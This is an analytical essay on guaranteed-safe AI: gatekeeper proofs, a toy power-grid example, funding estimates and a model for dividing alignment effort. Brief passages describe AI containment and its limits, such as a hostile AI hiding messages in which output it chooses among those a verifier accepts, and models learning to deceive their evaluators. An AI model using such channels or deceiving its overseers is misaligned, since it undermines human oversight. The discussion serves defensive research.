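# How Much Alignment Research Effort Should Go to Guaranteed-Safe AI?

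## What is guaranteed-safe AI, and what does it compete with?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of research programmes that would let powerful AI systems affect the world only through outputs that come with a mathematical assurance of safety. It is a branch of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, even when those systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Every programme in it has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs change its surroundings. A safety specification states formally which changes are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the AI, or its outputs, against the specification, and produces evidence that an outsider can audit.

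Developers today rely mostly on testing. An evaluator asks a model a finite set of questions, estimates how often the answers are unsafe and approves release if the rate is low enough. Red-teamers, skilled users who try to provoke bad behaviour, look for further failures. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the first thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argues that testing can reveal a problem but that a clean result shows little about prompts nobody tried. The thesis calls for an upper limit on the probability of harm that holds across a whole set of starting conditions, even an infinite one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the change they hope for with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

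### The power-grid example

Electricity supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. When they do not, the frequency of the alternating current drifts, and if it drifts too far, equipment disconnects itself and a blackout can follow. To cover shortfalls, operators keep spinning reserves, which are power stations running at part load. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, puts the yearly cost of balancing the British grid at over £3 billion and argues that AI could run grids with less waste. But a transformer might overheat in a heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output, and an AI that passed every test might never have encountered that combination.

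A toy version shows how the three parts fit together. Suppose that once a minute an AI proposes settings for a grid's generators and batteries. The safety specification is that the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The core of the world model is the standard equation for how fast frequency moves:

df/dt = (50 / 2H) × p

Here p is the surplus or shortfall of power as a fraction of the grid's capacity, and H, in seconds, measures the inertia of the grid's spinning machinery. If H is 4 seconds, the frequency changes by 6.25 × p hertz every second. The model also needs an assumption about what can go wrong, such as one sudden loss or surge per minute, of at most 3 per cent of capacity.

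The AI proposes settings under which batteries cancel any such shock after one second. The frequency can then move at most 6.25 × 0.03 × 1, or about 0.19 hertz. Starting from 50, it stays between 49.81 and 50.19, and this calculation is the proof. A cheaper proposal relies on reserves that take three seconds. The frequency could then fall by 0.56 hertz to 49.44, so no valid proof exists and the settings never reach the grid.

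A real grid has far more variables. In Dalrymple's account, engineers would use AI to help translate requirements into equations, such as a minimum voltage or a set number of minutes of backup power. The AI would have to prove that its actions keep these quantities within bounds under every operating condition, and a separate program would check the proof. This kind of program, called a gatekeeper, lets an AI's output affect the world only if the accompanying proof is valid.

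The gatekeeper can be much simpler than the AI because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark (2025) says in *Provably Safe AI* that a checker needs only 300 lines of Python. Even if the AI searches for a long time and returns a proof that no person could follow, the checker only has to confirm that each step obeys the rules. People therefore have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification, but not the AI.

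A guarantee can be probabilistic rather than a flat yes or no. The sample specification in Dalrymple's thesis sets a limit of one in 10,000 on the probability that someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been safe had the controller done nothing. This excludes accidents that would have happened anyway. An even weaker guarantee is an estimate of risk that approaches the true figure only as the verifier does more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof concise enough for people to read and check. They place strong guarantees at level 8 and above.

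### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof holds only relative to the world model, which may be wrong. If two power stations fail together and remove 10 per cent of capacity, the frequency in the toy grid falls by more than 0.6 hertz in the first second and leaves the safe band. This can happen even though every step of the proof is correct, because the premise about 3 per cent was false.

Defenders of the approach reply that a model can be true without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees without giving an exact value. The grid's engineers could likewise allow for shocks of 15 per cent, which would mean holding more reserves. Some error will remain, and it accumulates. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a proof covering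 n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000 and a thousand steps, that is about 90 per cent, which is poor for a national grid.

This is one reason to verify a short stretch of time and then verify again. It is also why the proposals include runtime monitoring, which compares incoming measurements with the model's predictions. An operator cannot simply switch off a grid when measurements and predictions diverge, so the design needs a cruder, trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. The backup also makes the main proof easier. In one existing design, the black-box simplex architecture, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety over the next couple of steps.

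The specification can also be wrong. An AI could hold the toy grid's frequency steady by cutting off a city's supply, and the gatekeeper would allow it because the specification doesn't forbid blackouts. Automation does not yet solve this problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal statements often gets the meaning wrong, even though the syntax is usually correct.

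The guarantee also doesn't cover the AI's motives. A valid proof about a set of generator settings is still valid if a hostile system found it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explicitly says that the approach tries to contain an advanced system while still getting useful work out of it, rather than shape its goals or intentions. A hostile AI would keep some freedom, because many different outputs may pass the check, and its choice among them could carry a hidden message or serve some purpose the specification overlooks. One proposed remedy is to also require a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which leaves it one bit of influence. Grid settings are rarely unique, so the practical version for a grid would limit how much information the choice can carry.

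### Proofs about outputs and proofs about networks

These researchers usually plan to verify something smaller than a large language model. Formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a precisely stated specification, is laborious even for fairly simple programs, and a large neural network is a mass of learned numbers with no readable design.

Tegmark would deploy only software that the powerful network writes, not the network itself. People would write a specification, and the network would write ordinary software and a proof that the software meets the specification. Tegmark compares this to a brilliant researcher who invents a new way to fly a rocket. People would ask for the researcher's code and verify it instead of asking the researcher to steer.

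Dalrymple's original plan stays closer to neural networks. It starts from a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, and retrains or shrinks it into a controller for a single job, designed from the start to be easy to verify. Even so, Ammann accepts in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the thesis, that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. The alternative is a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the property. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the system moves, much as a marble loses height while it settles in a bowl. Finding such a function proves that the system settles, without the need to trace every path it might take. AI searches for the certificate, and a small checker confirms it.

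*Containment Verification* (2026) verifies the software between the AI and the outside world rather than the AI itself. It assumes the AI might return any action, so the guarantee holds for any model, aligned or not. The guarantee covers only dangers that involve crossing that software boundary, such as unauthorised network traffic or irreversible payments.

Guaranteed-safe AI works best where the science is solid and chaos does not dominate, such as in power grids, supply chains and industrial control. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that it is a poor way to build a safe chatbot, because nobody knows how to specify safety for open-ended conversation. The other agendas do cover open-ended conversation, which is much of what people now use AI for.

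### The rival agendas

Prosaic methods train and test models of the current kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human judgement with an AI's judgement, guided by written principles. Both methods also make models more useful, so companies have commercial reasons to pay for them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists many assumptions behind this work, including the hope that models will find it hard to deceive without practice, and that training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour. An obvious worry is that a model could learn to look good to its judges without being good, and would still score well.

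Scalable oversight tries to help the judges evaluate AI output more accurately. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a person, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Other schemes use AI assistants to find flaws in another system's work, or to research better methods of oversight. Like the gatekeeper, these methods rely on answers being easier to check than to produce. But in scalable oversight, a person, or a model standing in for one, weighs arguments in ordinary language. This makes it possible to judge questions nobody can formalise, though a false argument can persuade the judge.

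Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In its ambitious form, researchers break a network into interacting components, describe what each one computes, and intervene on them to confirm the description. If this succeeds, an overseer might be able to catch deception that never shows in behaviour. Arb Research classes this as work aimed at the worst case, and Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* gives the formal programmes the same label, so the two compete more closely than they seem to. Dalrymple and colleagues also treat interpretability as another possible route to guarantees, in which researchers extract a readable policy from the network and prove properties of that policy. They suspect that a readable world model will often be easier to obtain than a readable policy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well,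 but they leave the question to experiment.

A developer could use all of these approaches together, and Dalrymple and colleagues want a portfolio that runs from cheap tests to ambitious proofs. But the agendas compete for researchers and money.

### How hard might alignment be?

How much effort should go to proofs depends on how well the other methods will work, which nobody knows. Samuel Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which builds on a sketch by the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, ranks the possibilities on a scale. Each level is defined by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, roughly AI powerful enough to remake the world. The right-hand column below adds four kinds of world that loosely match the levels.

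| Level | What would be enough | Kind of world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special; models behave sensibly by default | Easy |
| 2–3 | Human feedback, then Constitutional AI | Easy |
| 4–5 | Scalable oversight, then oversight improved by AI researchers | Moderate |
| 6 | Oversight that uses advanced interpretability | Moderate |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain | Hard, if a specification is possible |
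| 8–9 | Theory worked out in advance, or a replacement for deep learning | Hard or out of reach |
| 10 | Nothing | Out of reach |

Two thresholds divide the scale. Martin assumes that past level 3, a model that understands its situation and earns perfect human feedback has probably learned to deceive its judges. Past level 7, systems take a "sharp left turn", suddenly gaining so much strategic ability that earlier alignment methods stop working. The levels are ordered but unevenly spaced, and Martin has a rough impression that the jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are big. The required level may climb as models improve. Martin placed GPT-4 between 2 and 3 and thought a successor might need 5.

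Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the same range into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific effort can avert it. Refinements of Constitutional AI are enough in the easier intermediate cases, while interpretability seems the most promising approach in the harder ones. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn others. A slightly less severe "near-pessimistic" case might call for a collective effort on safety research while AI progress halts.

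Neither Martin's scale nor Anthropic's three scenarios include formal verification. Yet the case for guaranteed-safe AI depends largely on worlds whose difficulty falls between Anthropic's harder intermediate cases and its pessimistic ones. A moderate world is one where prosaic methods, oversight and interpretability are probably enough, given sufficient effort. A hard world is one where those methods probably fail, but people could still write and enforce a formal specification of safety.

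The second half of that definition excludes some very difficult worlds. Level 7 fits the definition well, because systems there defeat oversight and interpretability tools while containment still holds. At level 8, Martin supposes that containment fails too, and a gatekeeper is a form of containment. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* sets the approach's upper limit at systems able to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. The excluded worlds are beyond the reach of both guaranteed-safe AI and its rivals, so they add nothing to the case for funding it.

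The allocation question is what fraction of all alignment research effort, the effort share x, should go to guaranteed-safe AI while nobody knows which of these worlds we are in. Moving researchers to proofs in a moderate world takes them away from methods that would have worked. In a hard world, the researchers who stay behind are refining methods that will probably fail. The right share depends on the probability of a hard world and on the delivery probability d, the chance that guaranteed-safe AI is usable before dangerous systems arrive. It also depends on the common-cause probability c, the chance that in a hard world a single cause defeats every approach at once. For example, a race to deploy could leave no time to finish a proof, run a debate or look inside the network.

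## How much effort does it receive now?

Whether the effort share x should rise or fall depends partly on its current value. Nobody publishes that number, so an estimate has to start from announced budgets and rough head counts. The estimate also depends heavily on which work counts as guaranteed-safe AI and who counts as the rest of the field.

### ARIA's £59 million

Safeguarded AI, the programme Dalrymple started at ARIA, has the largest published budget, which ARIA puts at £59 million in total. Work began in mid-2024 and, according to Ammann, who now directs the programme, will finish at the end of 2027. The budget averages just under £17 million a year over those three and a half years.

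The programme has two areas, tooling and applications. Tooling includes mathematical languages for writing world models and specifications, software that stores and checks proofs, and interfaces for people to review them. It also includes social-science research on who should set the specifications. The applications area puts the tools to use. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the tooling money but still had some left for applications.

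ARIA lists 22 theory projects, 16 of them at universities. One, in Birmingham, studies certificates for systems that behave partly at random. Together the theory projects should produce a single definition, about as long as a dissertation, of the languages the other teams will use. ARIA also offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for the software and the interfaces. The software and interface projects would last 27 or 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue.

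ARIA had set aside another £18 million for a single non-profit to develop the machine-learning side of the programme. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. It then cancelled the funding call and moved the money to tooling, because frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected.

The applications ARIA funds changed too. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine British teams working on quantitative guarantees for AI in safety-critical settings. One team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA is letting the first round of projects finish, but it dropped the second round and turned to cybersecurity. It now has £22 million in eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware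 secure. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices.

The cybersecurity money pays for few researchers. In its call for proposals, ARIA planned to give each team building software £2.5–3.5 million for 10 to 15 months, and expected a typical team to have two to four people. Computing could cost up to £200,000 per eight-week cycle. If the eight projects follow this pattern, they employ 16 to 32 people, at roughly £900,000 per person. Before these projects began, about 50 mathematicians and software engineers were working on the programme. Guaranteed-safe AI's share of alignment funding can therefore differ a good deal from its share of alignment researchers.

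### Other organisations

LawZero, a Canadian non-profit led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, has about 15 researchers and has raised $30 million. Its main project, Scientist AI, is meant to make predictions without acting on its own. It could estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. This use fits the definition of guaranteed-safe AI because a guarantee can be probabilistic, and Shallow Review lists LawZero in that category.

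LawZero is also one of the 60 teams that received grants from the British government's Alignment Project (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). That whole round, which covers fields from learning theory to economics, is less than half the size of ARIA's programme.

Arb Research also lists Atlas Computing and the Beneficial AI Foundation but gives no separate staff or budget figures for either. Atlas Computing develops AI tools that help people specify, write and verify code.

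Shallow Review estimates that 10 to 100 full-time staff work on guaranteed-safe AI as a whole. This is a rough guess, since the reviewers spent only about two hours on each agenda. ARIA's programme alone has about 50 people, so the bottom of the range now makes sense only under a very strict definition.

### The rest of the field

In 2025 about 620 people worked full time on technical AI safety at 68 organisations. Staff numbers had been growing by about 21 per cent a year, and at that rate would reach roughly 750 by late 2026. Some totals are around 1,250 because they include about 500 people who work on policy and governance.

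The count of 620 people omits researchers from both the numerator and the denominator of guaranteed-safe AI's share. It includes only one person at ARIA, because it covers employees and not the researchers who hold ARIA's grants. Taken literally, that would put ARIA's share below 0.2 per cent. The count also misses most Chinese institutes and academics who do relevant work under another label. Its numbers for the AI companies look very small, with 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta.

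Arb Research gives a very different impression of the companies, estimating that more than 500 people work on what it calls iterative alignment, roughly the training side of prosaic methods. That is at least five times the highest estimate for guaranteed-safe AI and at least fifty times the lowest. Arb Research qualifies the figure with "in some sense". The qualifier is reasonable because the figure covers the teams that train a model after its initial training on text, and some of their work, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, counts as alignment research rather than product development only under a broad definition.

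The money is harder to estimate. *Intervention Effectiveness Matrix*, an online reference page, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024 at $110–130 million and the companies' own safety research at more than $100 million. The second figure looks too low if the companies have 500 people on alignment, because it would come to about $200,000 a person, including computing. At $1 million a person, which is a guess but a more plausible one, the companies would be spending $500 million a year.

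### What belongs in the count?

The effort share is a fraction of alignment research, so it should include only people and money that could otherwise have gone to another alignment agenda. This excludes most commercial theorem proving. Companies train models to write formal proofs in mathematics, and those models would be useful for a gatekeeper, but the companies aren't taking staff away from debate or interpretability to build them. Including their budgets could make guaranteed-safe AI look well funded even if nobody were working on a world model or a safety specification. Whether this commercial spending makes some alignment spending unnecessary is a separate question.

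It is less clear whether software verification should count. A proof that a phone's code has no exploitable bugs does little to align an AI, although it might make it harder for an AI to break out of a secure system. Arb Research excludes security from its review, and by that rule most of ARIA's £22 million for cybersecurity would not count. There is a stronger case for counting the projects on containing AI agents, because a container for an AI agent is close to a gatekeeper. Depending on how strict the count is, it could include anywhere from none to all of the £22 million.

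Some theorists try to prove results about oversight, for instance that a safety process such as debate would succeed given enough good data, training time and network capacity. Arb Research describes this work, on asymptotic guarantees, as a response to the worry that formal verification may be too hard. It offers a guarantee but has no world model against which a verifier checks each output, so it belongs with scalable oversight rather than guaranteed-safe AI. Classifying it differently would make little difference to the total, because this work and a related effort to formalise explanations of neural networks employ perhaps 20 people between them.

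### A low and a high estimate

The low estimate of staff counts only people who work on a world model, a specification and a verifier together, for an AI system's outputs. Now that ARIA has cancelled the machine-learning part of its programme, ten people may be about right. The comparison group is 1,030 people, which is the 620 plus the 500 who work on iterative alignment, minus the 90 company staff already counted in the 620. The low funding estimate leaves out the cybersecurity projects. The remaining £37 million comes to about $14 million a year, at $1.30 to the pound.

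The high estimate of 100 people counts about 50 from ARIA's earlier projects, up to 32 on cybersecurity, 15 at LawZero and a few more at the smaller organisations. Its comparison group excludes the iterative-alignment teams, apart from the company staff in the original 620. The high funding estimate includes ARIA's full budget of $22 million a year and $10 million a year for LawZero, assuming LawZero's $30 million lasts three years.

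The middle estimate counts the 50 people at ARIA and the 15 at LawZero, and keeps the iterative-alignment teams in the comparison group. All the totals below include the guaranteed-safe work, without counting anyone twice. Philanthropic spending is set at $120 million in every row, and the companies' spending is set at $500 million in the low and middle rows and $100 million in the high row.

| Estimate | People | Share of people | Money per year | Share of money |
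|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 1,030 | 1% | $14m of $634m | 2% |
| Middle | 65 of 1,084 | 6% | $32m of $652m | 5% |
| High | 100 of 709 | 14% | $32m of $252m | 13% |

Guaranteed-safe AI therefore receives between 1 and 14 per cent of current alignment research effort, and about 5 per cent is a reasonable single estimate. Most of the spread comes from how strictly guaranteed-safe AI is defined and whether the companies' training teams count as alignment researchers.

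The high estimate is less reliable than the low one because it compares recent budgets for guaranteed-safe AI with philanthropic spending from 2024. New money has since gone to other agendas. Resolution, an organisation founded in 2026 to work mainly on scalable oversight and automated alignment research, has $160 million. Spread over three years, that money alone would lower the high estimate from 13 to about 10 per cent of funding.

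The share of money could also fall abruptly. ARIA supplies about two thirds of the money in the middle estimate, and its programme ends in December 2027. If nothing replaced that funding and all else stayed the same, the share would drop from 5 per cent to below 2.

### How experts rank formal verification

The work might receive a small share of effort because researchers have a low opinion of it. The best available check is *Expert Survey* (2025), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated each area from 1 to 5 on whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does over $10 billion of damage. They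 also rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a score out of 25.

Formal verification of AI systems came 54th of the 76 areas with enough answers to rank. Its 11 raters gave it an average of 3.82 for importance and 3.09 for tractability, which made its combined score 11.8. The top area, forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow, scored 21.25. "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures", which has a similar aim to guaranteed-safe AI, came 45th.

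This is a middling result, but only some of the rival agendas did better. Monitoring of AI agents came 4th and validation of interpretability methods 13th. Analysis of features and circuits inside networks, which is central to ambitious interpretability, came 60th, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the technique behind Constitutional AI, came 69th. Respondents generally preferred work that measures or monitors AI systems to work that tries to make them safe by design.

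The tractability question also puts a programme like ARIA's at a disadvantage. Ten million dollars over two years is a small sum for work that needs new mathematics and software before it can show results. ARIA's budget is more than seven times as large. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may count against long-term approaches.

With only 11 raters, the exact rank means little. If two of them had rated formval verification 5 instead of 3 on tractability, it would have climbed about ten places. The disagreement over verifiable architectures, the widest in the survey, is more informative. Their tractability ratings had a variance of 2.97, compared with about 4 for an even split between 1s and 5s. The average of 3.33 probably combines two groups, one that expects quick progress and one that expects almost none. The survey also closed before much of the recent improvement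 in AI's ability to write proofs, which may have changed some skeptics' minds.

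## How do credences become a share of effort?

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, such as 40 per cent confidence that the world is hard. The share of effort it supports depends on how much each approach would gain from extra work. Someone with that credence might sensibly give guaranteed-safe AI 40 per cent of all alignment effort, or none, or more than half.

Economists call that gain the marginal return, which here is how much one more unit of effort lowers the risk of catastrophe. Marginal returns usually shrink as an approach grows, because researchers tend to do the most promising work first. Suppose one more person would lower risk more in guaranteed-safe AI than in interpretability. Moving someone from interpretability to guaranteed-safe AI then reduces total risk, and moving a second person probably does too, though by less. The moves stop helping once an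 extra person would lower risk equally in either field. The best split therefore equalises marginal returns, unless one approach has the higher marginal return even when everyone already works on it.

### Kitcher's chemists

Philosophers of science faced this problem before AI researchers did. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs and rule out possible structures, or they can guess and build toy models. They all agree that X-rays give a chemist a better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only guessing could have found the structure, so they still haven't found it. Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but someone who could assign the chemists to methods would have had some of them guess, even though they all thought guessing was less likely to work.

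Kitcher supposes that n people working on X-rays succeed with probability A(1 − e^(−kn)). A is the chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly the method responds to effort. Guesswork has the same form with a lower ceiling, B. If there are N chemists and the two methods never both succeed, marginal returns are equal when

A·e^(−kn) = B·e^(−k(N−n))

Taking logarithms gives the best number of chemists to put on X-rays:

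n = (kN + ln A − ln B) / 2k

With 100 chemists, ceilings of 60 per cent for X-rays and 30 per cent for guesswork, and k = 0.05, the formula puts 57 people on X-rays and 43 on guesswork, although everyone agrees that X-rays are twice as promising. The community then has an 83 per cent chance of success, compared with 60 per cent if everyone uses X-rays. Most of the last 43 people on X-rays would add almost nothing, because the first 57 already bring the method close to its ceiling.

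Dividing the workforce is best only if ln A − ln B is less than kN, so the workforce has to be large, the methods responsive to added workers, or the ceilings close together. With ten chemists instead of 100, all ten should use X-rays.

Kitcher also asks what happens if the chemists care only about winning a prize, which goes with equal probability to anyone using the successful method. Some will leave the crowded method because they have a better chance of winning with the other. In the 100-person example, they settle at 72 on X-rays and 28 on guesswork, and the community has an 81 per cent chance of success. This is most of the way to the best split, but it still leaves too many chemists on X-rays.

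### Parallel research in economics

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, found the same bias with a different model. They assume that society benefits only from the best result. Parallel projects can still be worthwhile because nobody knows which will succeed, but they help less when they are more similar. If two teams each have a 40 per cent chance of success and follow the same idea, so that they succeed or fail together, the second team adds nothing. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent. If only one of their approaches can be right, that probability is 80 per cent. Dasgupta and Maskin note that basic research sometimes resembles this case.

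In the model, rival teams choose projects that are too similar. If a team moves to a less similar project, its rival becomes more likely to succeed in cases where the team fails. Society gains from this but the team doesn't, so the team has too little reason to move. The result depends on a winner-takes-all reward, which only loosely describes alignment research. Still, the result suggests that the present split between agendas is weak evidence about the best split. Researchers could have arrived at the present split even if they all agreed that a different one would be safer.

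Much of the older work on parallel research came from weapons development. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended that the US Air Force run parallel projects when it wanted a large technical advance, the best design was uncertain and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reworks Nelson's example of a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and has a 40 per cent chance of revealing a good design. A good design costs another $50 million to finish, and a poor one $100 million. Building two prototypes instead of one lowers the expected total cost from $90 million to $88 million and the expected time from 58 months to about 51, because a second chance of finding a good design saves more than the extra prototype costs.

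Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of testing designs one after another. Testing up to three in sequence lowers the expected cost to about $80 million but takes almost 66 months. Parallel work mainly saves time. An alignment field with decades to spare could try prosaic methods first and turn to proofs only if those methods failed, but a field with a few years has to work on both at once.

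The atomic bomb project is Scherer's most famous example. In 1942 the US authorities backed five ways of producing the bomb's nuclear material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and carried four through to production. Expert opinion about the five changed order several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but less than a year later the authorities cancelled its production plant. However, a wartime government could fund another method without taking money from the others, whereas the alignment agendas compete for a fixed total of research effort.

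### Why exponentials?

The model below assumes, as Kitcher's does, that the chance of failure falls exponentially with effort. Search theory offers a simple justification. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) describes Bernard Koopman's work for the US Navy, which he wrote up in 1946. A ship searches an area for a submarine along a random path. If we divide the path into m short pieces, and the ship has an independent chance c/m of spotting the submarine on each, the probability that it misses every time is (1 − c/m)^m, which approaches e^(−c) as the pieces get shorter. Doubling the effort doubles c and squares the probability of failure, so a 50 per cent chance of failure becomes 25 per cent.

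Koopman then considered a submarine that might be in either of two areas. If one area is much more likely, the ship should spend all its time there. Past a certain threshold, it should divide its time, and the split depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, much as in Kitcher's formula. In alignment, the two areas correspond to the moderate world and the hard world. Researchers don't know which world they are in, and most of the effort suited to one is wasted in the other.

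The analogy requires research to consist of many small, independent attempts, which is only roughly true. Economists have still found the exponential form useful for AI risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that part of the risk falls exponentially with spending and that spending doesn't reduce the rest.

### The model

Let p be the credence in the hard world, so that 1 − p is the credence in the moderate one. The effort share x goes to guaranteed-safe AI, and 1 − x goes to prosaic methods, oversight and interpretability together. Each group of approaches has a rate in each world, and a higher rate means that effort reduces risk faster. **Every rate here is an assumption**, chosen to fit the definitions of the two worlds rather than measured:

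| Rate | Other methods | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate world | 3 | 0.2 |
| Hard world | 0.3 | 1 |

The probability of catastrophe is then

R(x) = (1−p)·exp(−3(1−x) − 0.2x) + p·exp(−0.3(1−x) − x)

where exp(y) means e to the power y. If all effort goes to the other methods, catastrophe follows with probability 5 per cent in the moderate world and 74 per cent in the hard one. If all of it goes to guaranteed-safe AI, the figures are 82 and 37 per cent. So even a field that did nothing but formal work would fail in more than a third of hard worlds.

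Adding up the terms inside each exponential gives

R(x) = (1−p)·exp(−3 + 2.8x) + p·exp(−0.3 − 0.7x)

The first part rises with x, because formal work takes people away from methods that would have succeeded in the moderate world. The second part falls with x. At the best split, a small increase in x adds as much risk through the first part as it removes through the second:

2.8(1−p)·exp(−3 + 2.8x) = 0.7p·exp(−0.3 − 0.7x)

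Collecting the terms in x on one side gives

exp(3.5x) = 0.25·exp(2.7)·p/(1−p) = 3.72·p/(1−p)

and therefore

**x = ln(3.72·p/(1−p)) / 3.5**

If the formula gives a negative number, the best share is zero. If it gives more than 1, everything should go to guaranteed-safe AI.

If p is 50 per cent, moving the first 1 per cent of all effort into guaranteed-safe AI removes about 0.26 percentage points of risk through the hard world and adds 0.07 through the moderate one. At a share of 38 per cent, both effects are about 0.20 points, so moving more effort would not reduce total risk. At 60 per cent, moving another 1 per cent would remove 0.17 points and add 0.37.

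| Credence in hard world (p) | Best share (x) | Risk at zero share | Risk at 5% share | Risk at best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 18.8% | 18.9% | 18.8% |
| 30% | 13% | 25.7% | 25.5% | 25.3% |
| 50% | 38% | 39.5% | 38.6% | 35.6% |
| 70% | 62% | 53.4% | 51.8% | 42.1% |

Guaranteed-safe AI should get no effort below a credence of about 21 per cent and all of it above about 90 per cent. The present share of roughly 5 per cent would be right for someone with a credence of about 24 per cent. Estimates of that share range from 1 to 14 per cent, which corresponds to credences from about 22 to 30 per cent. If these rates were correct, fairly ordinary disagreements about difficulty would justify very different budgets.

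The benefit of formal work also depends on the credence. Moving from no formal work to the best share lowers risk by only 0.4 points at a credence of 30 per cent, but by more than 11 points at 70 per cent. An approximate share does nearly as well as the best one, because risk changes slowly near the minimum. At a credence of 50 per cent, any share between 25 and 50 per cent keeps risk within 0.6 points of the minimum.

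Acting on the wrong credence increases risk. Suppose the right credence is 30 per cent but the funder acts on 50. The funder then gives formal work 38 per cent of effort instead of 13, and risk is about 1.8 points higher than necessary. Acting on 30 when the right credence is 50 raises risk by almost exactly the same amount, so with these rates the model gives no general reason to err towards more or less formal work.

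### How much the rates matter

The hard-world rate for guaranteed-safe AI is probably the most doubtful of the four. Suppose it is 0.6 instead of 1, perhaps because the work has a substantial chance of arriving too late. A field devoted entirely to formal work would fail in 55 per cent of hard worlds instead of 37. The threshold for funding any formal work rises from 21 to about 39 per cent, so someone who gives the hard world a 30 per cent chance would go from funding some to funding none. At a credence of 50 per cent, the best share falls from 38 to 15 per cent.

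The result is almost the same if guaranteed-safe AI keeps its rate of 1 but the other methods are twice as useful in the hard world, with a rate of 0.6 instead of 0.3. The threshold is again about 39 per cent, and the best share at a credence of 50 per cent is 14 per cent. Anyone arguing for formal verification therefore has to show that it beats the alternatives in a hard world, not just that it would help.

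Less obviously, the best share for guaranteed-safe AI rises with the rate for other methods in the moderate world. At a credence of 50 per cent, raising that rate from 3 to 4 increases the share from 38 to 45 per cent, while lowering it to 2 reduces the share to 30 per cent. When prosaic methods work very well in the moderate world, fewer people are needed to make that world safe, and the rest can prepare for the hard one. Evidence that prosaic methods work well may also lower p, however, which would reduce the share.

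The size of the whole field matters even more. If the extra people are as productive as the first, doubling the total effort doubles all four rates. The threshold then falls from 21 per cent to about 2 per cent, and the best share at a credence of 50 per cent rises to 57 per cent. With half the effort, the threshold is about 51 per cent. As in Kitcher's condition on the size of the workforce, a small field should concentrate on its most promising approach, while a large one can also work on others in case that approach fails. At its recent rate of growth the field doubles in under four years, so the case for guaranteed-safe AI could strengthen even if nobody's credence in a hard world changed.

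### Where the diversification comes from

In the model, splitting effort between the two approaches is best only because researchers don't know which world they are in. If they knew, it would be best to specialise. In the moderate world, each unit of effort does more good in the other methods (3 against 0.2), and in the hard world it does more good in guaranteed-safe AI. This is true however the effort is already divided, because the effects of the two approaches add up inside the exponential.

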